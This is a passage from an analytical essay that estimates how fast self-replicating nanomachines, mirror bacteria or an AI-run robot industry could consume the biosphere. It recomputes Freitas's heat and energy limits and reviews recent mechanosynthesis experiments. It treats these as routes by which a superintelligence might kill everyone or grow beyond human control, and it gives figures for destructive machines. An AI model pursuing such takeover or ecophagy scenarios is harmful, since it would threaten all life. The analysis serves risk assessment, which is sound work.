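Here E is the heat released in the last cycle, t is the cycle's length, P is the power from sunlight and T is the surface temperature. The letter σ is the constant from the radiation law, and ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. Solving for t gives the shortest last cycle that keeps the planet at or below a chosen temperature:

t = E ÷ (4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴ − P)

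Freitas sets ε at 0.97, the value for carbon black, and P at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. With no machines, these values give the planet a temperature of 281 kelvin.

The heat E depends on how wasteful the building process is. Drexler estimated that ordinary, irreversible methods would release about 100 MJ for each kilogram of product. He also argued that a process made of nearly reversible steps might release as little as 0.1 MJ. Freitas's results for the two cases are:

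| Average surface temperature | Shortest last cycle at 100 MJ/kg | Shortest last cycle at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 °C of warming) | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | about 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K | about 12 days | 17 minutes |

The earlier doublings take time too, once the machines reach the heat limit. With a replication time of 100 seconds and a ceiling of 300 kelvin, they get there in less than two hours, when their total mass is only about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg. From then on the total heat output can't rise, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Counting back from the end, the times add up as

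t + t/2 + t/4 + … ≈ 2t

The machines would therefore grow freely for about two hours, and the remaining doublings would take about seven months. Machines that copied themselves ten times faster would shorten the total by less than two hours.

Freitas gives most prominence to two times, 20 months for 4 °C of warming and seven months at 300 kelvin. The first covers only the last cycle, while the second covers two such cycles. Over two cycles, the 4 °C case would take a little over three years.

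### Recomputing the heat

Freitas defines the 100 MJ as heat per kilogram of finished machine, but his times fit 100 MJ per kilogram of the entire biomass. In his formula, a planet at 300 kelvin can shed about 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts of heat from machines. Over a last cycle of 10⁷ seconds, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 MJ for every kilogram of biomass. Yet the finished machines have only 23% of that mass, and the last cycle builds only half of them. His count of 17 doublings from 5 × 10¹⁰ kg also leads to the mass of the whole biosphere, not the mass of the machines.

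Counting energy only for the material that ends up in finished machines cuts the heat of the last cycle almost ninefold. Taking apart the unused 77% would also use energy, which could justify the larger figure. But most of that 77% is water and other simple molecules, and it is hard to see why a machine would use 100 MJ on a kilogram of water.

Freitas's figure for biomass is itself too high. He cites *Carbon pools and flux of global forest ecosystems* for his carbon total, but that study's 1,146 billion tonnes covers forest vegetation and soils together, with more than two thirds of it in soil and peat. *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*, a report by the UN's climate panel, has a table whose forest entries add up to the same total, with only 359 billion tonnes in vegetation. Freitas seems to have counted dead matter in the soil as living. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all living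 things contain 550 billion tonnes of carbon, about half his figure. His total mass is further off, since Elhacham and colleagues put all living things at 2.2 × 10¹⁵ kg including their water, less than half of his 5 × 10¹⁵ kg.

A third correction works in the other direction. The greenhouse effect makes the real Earth shed extra heat less easily than Freitas's carbon-black planet does. If the Earth starts at today's 288 kelvin, the heat balance from the first section allows machines to release about 7 × 10¹⁵ watts for 4 °C of warming and 2 × 10¹⁶ watts for warming to 300 kelvin.

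The table applies the corrections one after another. All the times cover the whole period at the heat limit, at 100 MJ per kilogram.

| Assumptions | Total heat | Time at 4 °C of warming | Time at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10²⁴ J | 38 months | 7 months |
| Heat only for finished machines | 1.2 × 10²³ J | 4 months | 25 days |
| Also 550 billion tonnes of carbon | 5.5 × 10²² J | 2 months | 12 days |
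| Also today's reflection and greenhouse effect | 5.5 × 10²² J | 3 months | 1 month |

Machines that kept the warming to 4 °C would then need about three months, not three years. If they took the 20 months that Freitas gives, they would warm the planet by only about 0.6 °C, which weakens his argument that the heat would give defenders plenty of warning. The three-month figure is also close to the few months in which MIRI thinks self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable, but it applies only to machines of this kind, and only if someone has already spread them around the world.

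The times are at least as uncertain as the estimate of living carbon behind them.

### Whether there is enough energy

If building the machines takes 100 MJ per kilogram, energy supply would limit them before waste heat did. Burning all living matter, once dried, would release about 2.2 × 10²² joules. Turning all of its carbon into machines would take 5.5 × 10²² joules, and the machines couldn't build with carbon they had burned. If they had no other source of energy, less than a third of the carbon could end up in machines. Burning the rest would still destroy the biosphere, and would add about 180 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air. Freitas wrote that conversion might never reach completion on chemical energy alone.

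Sunlight could make up the difference, but slowly. Freitas estimates elsewhere in the paper that machines covering all the land could collect about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. At that rate, collecting 5.5 × 10²² joules would take three and a half months. If the machines could tolerate a hotter planet, energy supply would therefore limit them more than heat would.

Both limits depend on the 100 MJ, the least certain number in the calculation. Freitas argued that early molecular machines were unlikely to do much better than natural enzymes, and he put the biosphere's own figure at about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. But 38 MJ is roughly the energy that plants store in each kilogram of carbon they capture. A machine that consumed the plants could recover that energy, so the figure is little guide to how much energy efficient chemistry must lose as heat. If diamondoid machines could match growing bacteria,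 at about 10 MJ per kilogram, the three months would shrink to about nine days, and living matter would contain enough energy to turn more than 90% of its carbon into machines.

At 0.1 MJ per kilogram, heat would barely limit the speed of conversion. The corrected calculation gives about two hours for 4 °C of warming, which is no longer than replication takes anyway. Freitas points out that no known design comes near this efficiency. Wood also holds several megajoules more energy per kilogram of carbon than diamond does. Even perfectly efficient machines that turned wood into diamond and water would have to release that surplus as heat, unless they stored it by making some kind of fuel. Without such storage, conversion would take several days if warming were limited to 4 °C.

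### Where the heat would go

A conversion that lasted only weeks would end before the planet settled at the temperature in Freitas's equation, so the warming during that time would depend heavily on where the heat went. Spread evenly through the oceans, 5.5 × 10²² joules would warm them by about 0.01 °C. The same heat would warm the air by about 11 °C if all of it stayed there.

Freitas expected most of the heat to stay near the machines at first, because they would sit on the plants they were eating, under a thin insulating layer of still air. He calculated that the machines and their food would warm by about 5,000 °C if none of the heat from burning the biosphere escaped.

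The heat would also be very uneven. The climate panel's table lists 212 billion tonnes of carbon in the vegetation of tropical forests, which cover 17.6 million square kilometres. That is about 12 kg per square metre. Converting it in a month at 100 MJ per kilogram would release more than 450 watts per square metre, day and night, roughly twice what the ground there gets from the Sun. Deserts have about 0.2 kg per square metre and would hardly warm. So machines in a rainforest would have to work more slowly than the global average allows, or the forest might burn and turn much of the carbon they need into carbon dioxide.

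Machines could avoid all this by working slowly, but plants grow back. Freitas estimates that the biosphere could replace between 0.4% and 10% of its mass each year. Machines that consumed less than that each year might never finish.

### Starting in the sea

Freitas also considered machines that would multiply elsewhere before attacking life on land. One version, which he calls grey plankton, would multiply on the seabed. He estimated that methane frozen into the sediment or trapped beneath it holds 1–2 × 10¹⁶ kg of carbon, and carbon dioxide dissolved in seawater another 3.8 × 10¹⁶ kg. Most later estimates for the methane are several times lower, but the sea still holds far more carbon than all living things combined.

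Grey plankton in deep water would have much less usable energy. Methane and carbon dioxide can react to form carbon and water, but this yields only 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and a machine needs 100 MJ per kilogram, 200 times as much. Burning the methane would yield about 74 MJ per kilogram of carbon, but deep water contains little oxygen. Freitas suggests that the machines could bring oxygen down from the surface in tiny pressurised tanks. How fast they could copy themselves would then depend on how fast they could carry it through several kilometres of water.

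### Starting on bare rock

Machines made of silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen could grow on rock, which is rich in all five. Freitas calls them grey lichens. They would run on sunlight, and with his figure of 6 × 10¹⁵ watts for all the land, they could build at most 6 × 10⁷ kg of machines a second. At that rate, their mass would equal his figure for the biosphere after 2.6 years, and they would have converted about the top centimetre of the land. Matching the current estimate of dry living mass, 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg, would take seven months and about three millimetres of rock.

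This is much slower than two hours, and it assumes that the machines cover all the land from the start. But grey lichens would not run out of material, and they would add little heat because they are powered by sunlight. They would kill most land plants just by covering the ground, long before they matched the plants in mass.

### Starting in the air

The airborne version, grey dust, would build itself from carbon dioxide, nitrogen, oxygen and water vapour, and would run on sunlight. The air now contains about 9 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon, more than all living things do, but it is so thinly spread that the rate at which carbon dioxide molecules hit a machine limits how fast it can copy itself. Freitas calculates that a spherical machine with a radius of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) would need about 12,000 seconds to collect enough carbon for a copy, and 11,000 to 53,000 seconds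 to collect enough light.

Smaller machines copy themselves faster because they have more surface area for their mass. Ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, so a machine needs a shield to survive long enough to reproduce, and this sets the minimum size. Freitas calculates a radius of 275 nanometres, most of it graphite shielding, and a copying time of about 2,750 seconds.

After two days, one such machine would have enough descendants to shade the whole Earth, if winds could spread them that fast. Their combined cross-section would then equal the Earth's surface area, and they would begin to block one another's light. Growth would slow from exponential to a constant rate, a slowdown Freitas calls the opacity brake. The machines would take another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the air.

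When the brake set in, about 37% of direct sunlight would still get through, because machines scattered at random overlap. At Freitas's growth rate, though, that would fall below 1% in only about three more hours.

When the brake sets in, the dust would weigh about 3.7 × 10¹¹ kg, or one three-thousandth of the dry mass of living things. Five times as much would stop nearly all photosynthesis. Freitas makes a similar point about machines built to destroy living matter instead of using it. They could multiply quietly to some modest number and then all attack at once. He calculates that about 40 grams of them, or 0.06% of a person's body weight, could kill that person in one second by drilling through tissue. Destroying life in these ways would take far less carbon, energy and time than turning it into machines.

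## Whether such small machines can be built

Freitas's calculations assume a machine whose arms each place about a million atoms a second. Nobody has built one. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) is still the most detailed argument that one could be built, and chemists and physicists have disputed it ever since. For three decades hardly anyone tested its central idea in a laboratory, but a Canadian company has published several relevant experiments since December 2025.

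### Drexler's machines

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react where they happen to meet. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine pushes reactive molecules together at chosen positions. An arm in a vacuum would carry a small reactive group to one spot on a workpiece, press until a bond forms and pull away.

*Nanosystems* contains a design for such an arm. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, with 49 parts and about four million atoms, not counting its base. It would work at room temperature, where every part jiggles with heat. The typical distance the tip strays is

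d = √(kT ÷ s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tip strays by 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times softer would stray by 0.2 nanometres and often hit the wrong atom. This is why Drexler wanted diamondoid parts.

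A stiff arm extremely rarely strays far from its intended position. Drexler calculated that his might make one mistake in 10¹⁵ operations, or one every 30 years at a million operations a second. His simplest complete assembler, which has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, could tolerate a much higher error rate. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts that rate at one in 10⁸. If placing each atom takes one operation, about four fifths of the copies made at that rate would contain no mistakes.

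Such machines would be fast because their parts move only short distances. A tip moving at one metre per second crosses 100 nanometres in a ten-millionth of a second. Drexler estimated in 1986 that a machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. He counted fewer than 150 million atoms and assumed a billion to be safe. *Nanosystems* allows more time. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's claims, including that molecular machinery could assemble a kilogram of products in under 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, and that production systems could double their own capital in the same time. At that pace, the 109 doublings from one of Freitas's machines to the biosphere would take about 13 days instead of three hours.

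### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He thought a machine would need to control ten or so atoms around each reaction, with a separate finger for each atom. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre across. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

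*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced letters the two men exchanged in a chemists' magazine. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms. He argued that the atoms in a reactive molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the molecule. Enzymes already do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

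Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes, which the Foresight Institute took as a concession, but he wrote that enzymes work in water and so cannot make silicon crystals, steel or anything else that water would spoil. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes, and that these could hold molecules in the best orientation for a reaction and keep them away from everything else they might react with.

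Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He agreed that two molecules pushed together will react, but said they usually won't react in the way the builder wants. The atoms have to follow a particular path as old bonds break and new ones form, and a simple arm controls only a few of the possible motions. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

The finger objections fail against what Drexler actually proposed. Smalley also overstated how much enzymes depend on water, since chemists had known from the 1980s that some of them keep working in nearly dry organic solvents. His point about the short list remained open, because only experiments or very good calculations could show how long the list is. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies similarly found no definitive theoretical analysis of how well such systems would perform and recommended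 funding experiments, according to the encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler*.

### Jones's case for soft machines

In *Soft Machines* (2004), the British physicist Richard Jones accepts that nanomachines are possible, since cells are full of them, but thinks Drexler based his designs on the wrong kind of engineering. Water is as thick to something 100 nanometres across as syrup is to us. Water molecules batter it constantly, and nearby surfaces pull on it strongly enough to stick, so a rigid gearbox would shake and clog.

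Cells use the same conditions. A protein starts as a floppy chain, and thermal motion moves it through many shapes until the attraction between its parts pulls it into the working one. The motor proteins that haul cargo around a cell depend on random jolts to reach their next foothold. Jones concluded that designers should use soft materials, water and self-assembly.

He also raised problems for diamondoid machines in particular. The atoms on the surface of a very small part might rearrange and spoil its shape. Friction between parts moving at the speeds Drexler proposed might produce too much heat. A machine that needs a clean vacuum inside also has to bring in raw material without letting in water or dirt.

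Drexler's designs keep their working parts in a sealed vacuum, which avoids the problem of water as long as the seal holds. Rintamaki, who sympathises with Drexler, thinks *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with Jones's concerns about thermal motion and errors. A sealed vacuum would work well for a factory that receives purified chemicals, but less well for a machine that has to get its raw material from wet wood, because every molecule it uses must pass through the seal. A designer could combine the two approaches, with enzymes outside to break down the wood and rigid machinery inside to build. But such a hybrid would have some of the weaknesses of cells, including their limited temperature range.

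### What experiments have achieved

A scanning probe microscope moves a sharp tip less than a nanometre above a surface, and it can push or lift single atoms. In 1990 researchers at IBM used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials at 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so they didn't have to break or make strong bonds. In 2003, as Rintamaki recounts, a Japanese team did both when it used mechanical contact to pick silicon atoms out of a crystal and put them back at 78 kelvin.

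The tip is usually the least controlled part of the experiment. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of work at the University of Nottingham and includes an electron microscope picture of a badly mangled tip. That tip had still moved caesium atoms with atomic precision, because nearly all of the interaction with the surface is through the one atom that sticks out slightly further than the rest. A bulky tip is therefore no obstacle on a flat surface, though it might be one inside a half-built machine.

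The Nottingham group also built clusters of copper atoms by depositing them from the tip. Lowering the tip directly over an atom only pushed it aside, but lowering it slightly off-centre added a second atom and then a third, forming a compact triangle that sliding atoms along the surface had never produced. However, the tip often dropped several atoms at once, and Alonso Perez and colleagues report that reliable single-atom deposition was the exception in their experience. Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem is a real nuisance with metal tips, though other laboratories have managed hundreds of consistent transfers.

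CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing, has found a way to avoid relying on a microscope tip of unknown structure. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles of tip and sample. They scattered tall, three-legged molecules over a silicon surface and moved a flat-topped silicon probe above them. Each molecule acts as a tip of known structure that both images the probe and reacts with it, so the building takes place on the probe. After using one molecule, the operator can simply move to the next.

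In their test, the operators removed an iodine atom that capped the molecule, exposing a pair of carbon atoms that bonds readily to hydrogen. They lined up the pair with one hydrogen atom on the probe, switched off the voltage and brought the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. When they are far apart, the energy barrier to moving the hydrogen is about 1.2 electronvolts, far too high to cross at 4.4 kelvin. As the gap closes, the barrier disappears and the hydrogen moves to the carbon pair. Motion alone drives the reaction, as in the mechanosynthesis Drexler described.

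Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to add material. They removed two hydrogen atoms to prepare a site, then pressed the carbon pair onto it, and the pair stayed there when they pulled back. Nine transfers made an X of 18 carbon atoms. They could also make a four-carbon chain by adding a second pair on top of the first. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon, where the same molecule sometimes left its carbon behind and sometimes tore out a silicon atom. Replacing one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon made it tear out silicon every time.

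| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair at a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen a chain beside a finished one | 4 K | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom, modified molecule | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
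| Remove one silicon atom, modified molecule | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

These results lengthen Smalley's list only a little, because they cover a few reactions on one kind of crystal in a very cold vacuum. They also bear on Jones's worry about surfaces. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks, but when Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gaps rearranged themselves into a new pair. The company has patents on the method and does not publish the underlying data, though academics can request it. Freitas is a co-author of all three papers.

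The distance from Drexler's error rates is enormous. If each step fails with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest structure for which Cowie and colleagues report success rates at every stage has eight carbon atoms. Building it takes four transfers, which would all succeed about 70% of the time. If each step succeeded 93% of the time, 100 steps in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 tries. Building Drexler's simplest assembler two atoms at a time would take ten million steps. An even chance of a perfect copy would require an error rate about a million times lower than today's.

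A builder that notices and repairs its mistakes can tolerate far more of them. Blue and colleagues did this once, when they removed a stray silicon atom from the surface. Cells do it too when they copy DNA. The copying enzyme picks a wrong letter about once in 100,000, and proofreading and later repair reduce this to about one in a billion. But each inspection takes time, and in the experiments operators rescan the site after every approach.

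The best published speeds are for removing hydrogen from silicon with an electric current, which is easier than placing atoms. *Scaling up hydrogen depassivation lithography* (Owen, Fowler and Moheimani, 2025) gives about 100 atoms a second with atomic precision and about 1,000 without it. At 100 atoms a second, building a machine of 20 million atoms would take more than two days, and building a gram of carbon would take 16 trillion years. These speeds are a poor guide to how fast Drexler's arms would work, because today's microscopes move parts millions of times larger. But the first small arm would have to be built with slow tools.

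Software is starting to take over the operator's work. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that finds carbon monoxide molecules on copper, assigns each one a destination and learns how to drag it there. The system built a lattice that imitates graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Alonso Perez and colleagues are training similar software on the forces their microscope measures. They think anything like Drexler's factory would also need software that recognises objects, chooses the next step and corrects its own errors.

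### The argument over "diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky has used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for the machines with which an AI might kill everyone. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal found no use of the phrase earlier than a tweet from September 2021. Titotal, who consulted Philip Moriarty, the head of the Nottingham group, also found that research on building diamond mechanically had produced very little, and doubted that an AI could invent the technology in a short time.

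One critic replied that the evidence had almost no bearing on the real disagreement. titotal answered that the post was only about one proposed weapon and was not meant to refute AI risk as a whole. Other commenters suggested that an AI could mix diamondoid parts with biological ones, or use biology alone.

The investigation was right about the state of the field in 2023. Rintamaki agreed a few months later that no published experiment had followed up a 2008 theoretical study of tools for building diamond. But he blames this partly on funding and reputation. US nanotechnology funding went almost entirely to Smalley's kind of research, and many scientists treated Drexler's as pseudoscience. Because few people were paid to test Drexler's idea, thirty years with few results are weak evidence against it. The 2026 experiments have since transferred a pair of carbon atoms from a molecular tool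 to a chosen site, though onto silicon rather than diamond.

### Cells as a floor

People who expect a superintelligence to have powerful nanotechnology often fall back on an argument that does not depend on Drexler being right. Cells are already self-replicating machines built from molecular parts. Algae, for example, use sunlight to build themselves from air, water and a few minerals. Engineered biology can therefore do at least what algae do, even if diamondoid designs never work.

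The argument is sound, but it shows only that microscopic self-replicating machines are possible. It does not support the faster ecophagy times, because ordinary bacteria run out of phosphorus and energy long before they outweigh the biosphere. It also does not show that such a machine could work in boiling water or on molten rock. No known organism grows above about 122 °C, because the weak forces that hold proteins in shape fail.

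The main dispute is over how far a designer could improve on living cells. Yudkowsky thinks a great deal of improvement is possible, because evolution was stuck with folded proteins and could not switch to materials held together throughout by strong bonds. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* argues that each of the proposed advantages over cells fails. For example, a microscopic machine could not melt metal as a 3D printer melts plastic, because heat escapes too fast at that scale. A hot spot 100 nanometres across in water cools in about a ten-millionth of a second. A machine that relied on a rare element would often run short of it, just as algae often run short of iron.

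These objections work well against particular designs, but mechanosynthesis needs no melting, and the four-element replicator that Freitas thought possible would need little rare material. Some of the advantages Yudkowsky expects may also be smaller than they sound. Diamond is far stronger than protein, for example, but a microbe's growth rarely depends on its strength.

### Mirror-image bacteria

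A warning published in the journal *Science* in December 2024 suggests that even a machine no better than a cell could escape many of the checks on ordinary cells. Most large biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. All known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, but none exists. The warning came from 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells. They thought one was at least a decade away and asked that nobody make one unless research showed it to be safe.

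Their argument is mainly ecological. A microbe's population grows at the rate

r = g − m

where g is the rate at which cells divide and m the rate at which they die. In the sea, viruses and grazers kill bacteria about as fast as they divide, so r stays near zero. Viruses could not reproduce in a mirror cell, and many grazers could not digest one. Immune systems in animals and plants might also fail to recognise it, because they mostly detect microbes by the shape of their molecules. With m close to zero, even slow division would be enough. A microbe that divided once in ten days and hardly ever died would multiply about a hundred billion times in a year.

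Food is the main limit on a mirror bacterium, which could not use most of the sugars and amino acids that other organisms make. It would have to live on small molecules with no handedness, or on carbon dioxide and sunlight. The 2024 group thought soil, water and living hosts held enough of this food for some mirror bacteria to spread. Sceptics doubt that they would grow well enough on it to matter outside a laboratory, and some think immune systems would respond better than the group assumed. Nobody can test this directly without making the organism.

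At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, most participants agreed that nobody should create mirror cells, but they disagreed over how much to restrict research that could lead to them. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists think the danger is too remote to justify limits on that work.

Mirror bacteria also weaken the objection that evolution would already have produced any superior replicator. Evolution could not have reached them in small steps, because a partly mirror-image cell would not work. They would still be limited by the supply of phosphorus and nitrogen, whose atoms have no handedness. Mirror bacteria might kill a large share of plants and animals, but they could not turn more of the biosphere into copies of themselves than ordinary bacteria could.

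### Designing without experiments

The 2026 experiments depended on hundreds of attempts at single reactions. Yudkowsky has long argued that people learn only a small part of what they could from each experiment, so a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments. Critics reply that no one can know how a new device behaves until someone builds it. Who is right depends partly on how well anyone can compute the behaviour of molecules.

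Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in molecules since the 1920s. Solving it exactly is hopeless for all but small molecules, because the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially. If 50 electrons can occupy 50 orbitals, with half of them in each of the two spin states, the number of arrangements is

(50! ÷ (25! × 25!))² ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁸

Chemists therefore use approximations, and the common ones are often wrong by about 0.1 electronvolts for reactions. A reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier, so an error of that size in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold at room temperature.

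The carbon experiments happened to test this. When the operators pulled the molecule away, either the germanium-carbon bond or the silicon-carbon bond could break. Cowie and colleagues used simplified models to calculate strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond. The silicon bond, being slightly weaker, should have broken and left nothing on the surface, but the germanium bond broke in the great majority of attempts. The difference between the two strengths was too small for the method to resolve. A more detailed simulation that followed the atoms through the whole motion did give the observed result.

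Calculation did much better where the margin was large. Blue and colleagues reasoned that replacing germanium with carbon would strengthen the bond to 5.488 electronvolts and so favour tearing out silicon. They made the new molecule, and it worked in all 163 attempts. This supports Drexler's reply to doubts about computation, which is that an engineer does not need to predict every reaction and can use only those with large margins.

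Proteins give similar evidence. Predicting how natural proteins fold was hard for decades, but in 2003 biologists designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, because they could choose a sequence that folded predictably. AI systems now predict most natural folds well, having learned from more than 100,000 structures measured in laboratories over half a century. A superintelligence could reuse those measurements, but no such collection exists for mechanosynthesis.

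A whole machine is harder to simulate than one reaction. Simulations of moving atoms advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, so simulating an operation that lasts a microsecond takes about a billion steps, each covering millions of atoms. Engineers could simulate the parts separately, as they do for aircraft, but they would miss faults that appear only when the parts work together. The smallest cell that biologists had built by 2016 had 473 genes, and they did not know the function of about a third of them.

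Better reasoning could probably greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but it probably couldn't eliminate them for a machine with so many untested parts. The experiments could also be faster, since most of the delay today comes from large instruments and from people. A laboratory with working nanoscale arms could try millions of reactions a second, though the work would be slow until the first such arm existed.

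### What would settle the matter

Rintamaki lists five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. Experimenters have reached the first and are starting on the second. The four-carbon chains rise above the surface, and the Nottingham group has tentative evidence of a copper cluster that is not flat.

Building a stiff diamond part with a few thousand atoms in the right places would answer much of Smalley's last objection. If the part kept its shape at room temperature, it would also answer one of Jones's. Researchers could then measure friction at Drexler's speeds by sliding two such parts against each other. If the surfaces rearranged, or if the friction were hundreds of times higher than he calculated, his operating rates would be wrong, though slower machines might still be possible.

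Error rates are harder to establish. The 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2%. Showing directly that errors are rarer than one in 10⁸ would take about 300 million attempts without a failure, or nearly 600 years at one attempt a minute. An arm working at Drexler's speed could make that many in five minutes, so this test too has to wait until the first small arm is built.

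The dispute over design could progress sooner. Theorists could publish predictions for a few hundred new mechanosynthetic reactions, including some with narrow margins, before anyone tried them. If almost all the predictions proved correct, that would be good evidence that a much better designer could skip most of the laboratory work.

A machine that copied itself from raw biological material outside a laboratory vacuum would decisively demonstrate that ecophagy is possible, but nobody could safely run that test in the open. A machine that copied itself only from purified chemicals would prove Drexler right about factories but leave open whether a similar machine could copy itself from the raw material in a forest.

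## A robot industry that builds more of itself

A superintelligence could multiply its industry using mines, smelters, chip plants and robots of ordinary size, which together could build a second set of all of these. Because the set would replicate as a whole, the superintelligence would not need molecular machines or any single robot that could copy itself. The doubling time would depend mostly on how quickly heavy industry can reproduce its own equipment and power supply.

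### Three stages and their speeds

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides this kind of growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear phones with cameras so that it can watch and advise them. The note estimates that output could rise about tenfold, because more productive workers could double it, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again. This gain happens only once, since people can work only so fast.

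In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and growth can then compound. US manufacturers produce about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they could replace that capital in about two years if they made nothing else. (Forethought's note prints billions by mistake.) Better management by AI might cut this time to a year or less. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but including the factories needed to make the robots raises this estimate to about a year as well. Forethought estimates roughly a year for the first doublings, although the note's appendix also gives "a few years".

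Robots would also get cheaper with practice. In many industries, costs fall by half each time cumulative output has doubled a few times, and Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five doublings of the robot population for each doubling of its growth rate. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and growth becomes twice as fast after every three doublings. The total time is then

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

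for any number of doublings, which is impossible, so some physical limit has to end the acceleration. Their most aggressive extrapolation does reach a doubling time of less than a second.

For the third stage, very small machines, they think doubling times of days or weeks are possible. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, but flies and rats eat food that plants have already made, while a robot industry has to collect its own energy. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* now calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing, and it depends on the disputed machines described in the previous section. The second stage doesn't need those machines, and much better estimates exist for it.

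### A growth rate from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, works out the speed of the second stage from US government data in a 2026 series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The data include input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder adds figures for the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He then replaces the workers in his calculation with robots and computing.

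The calculation is easiest to follow with only one product, a general-purpose machine. Say that each unit of yearly output uses up a units of parts and materials and d units of wear, and needs k units of equipment to produce it. If everything left over goes into new equipment, then

1 = a + d + g × k

and the growth rate per year is

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

With a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and k = 0.8, g is 0.5. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by g, or about 1.4 years.

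For 398 industries at once, the same balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the output of every industry, and A, D and K are tables of the materials, wear and equipment that each industry needs from every other. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g, along with the mix of industries that achieves it. That mix looks very different from today's economy. Machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Robots and data centres would together make up only about 2%.

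The table adds Binder's complications one at a time, for factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at their cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice the capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment, 6 for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
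| Part of output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference. In the last row, which uses a standard economic model of how people weigh present goods against future ones, people reinvest a little over half of what they could. A superintelligence with no human customers could reinvest the full amount.

Worse ore would slow growth only slightly. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two or three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, but metal mining is such a small part of the economy that this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, and a system indifferent to the climate could keep burning it.

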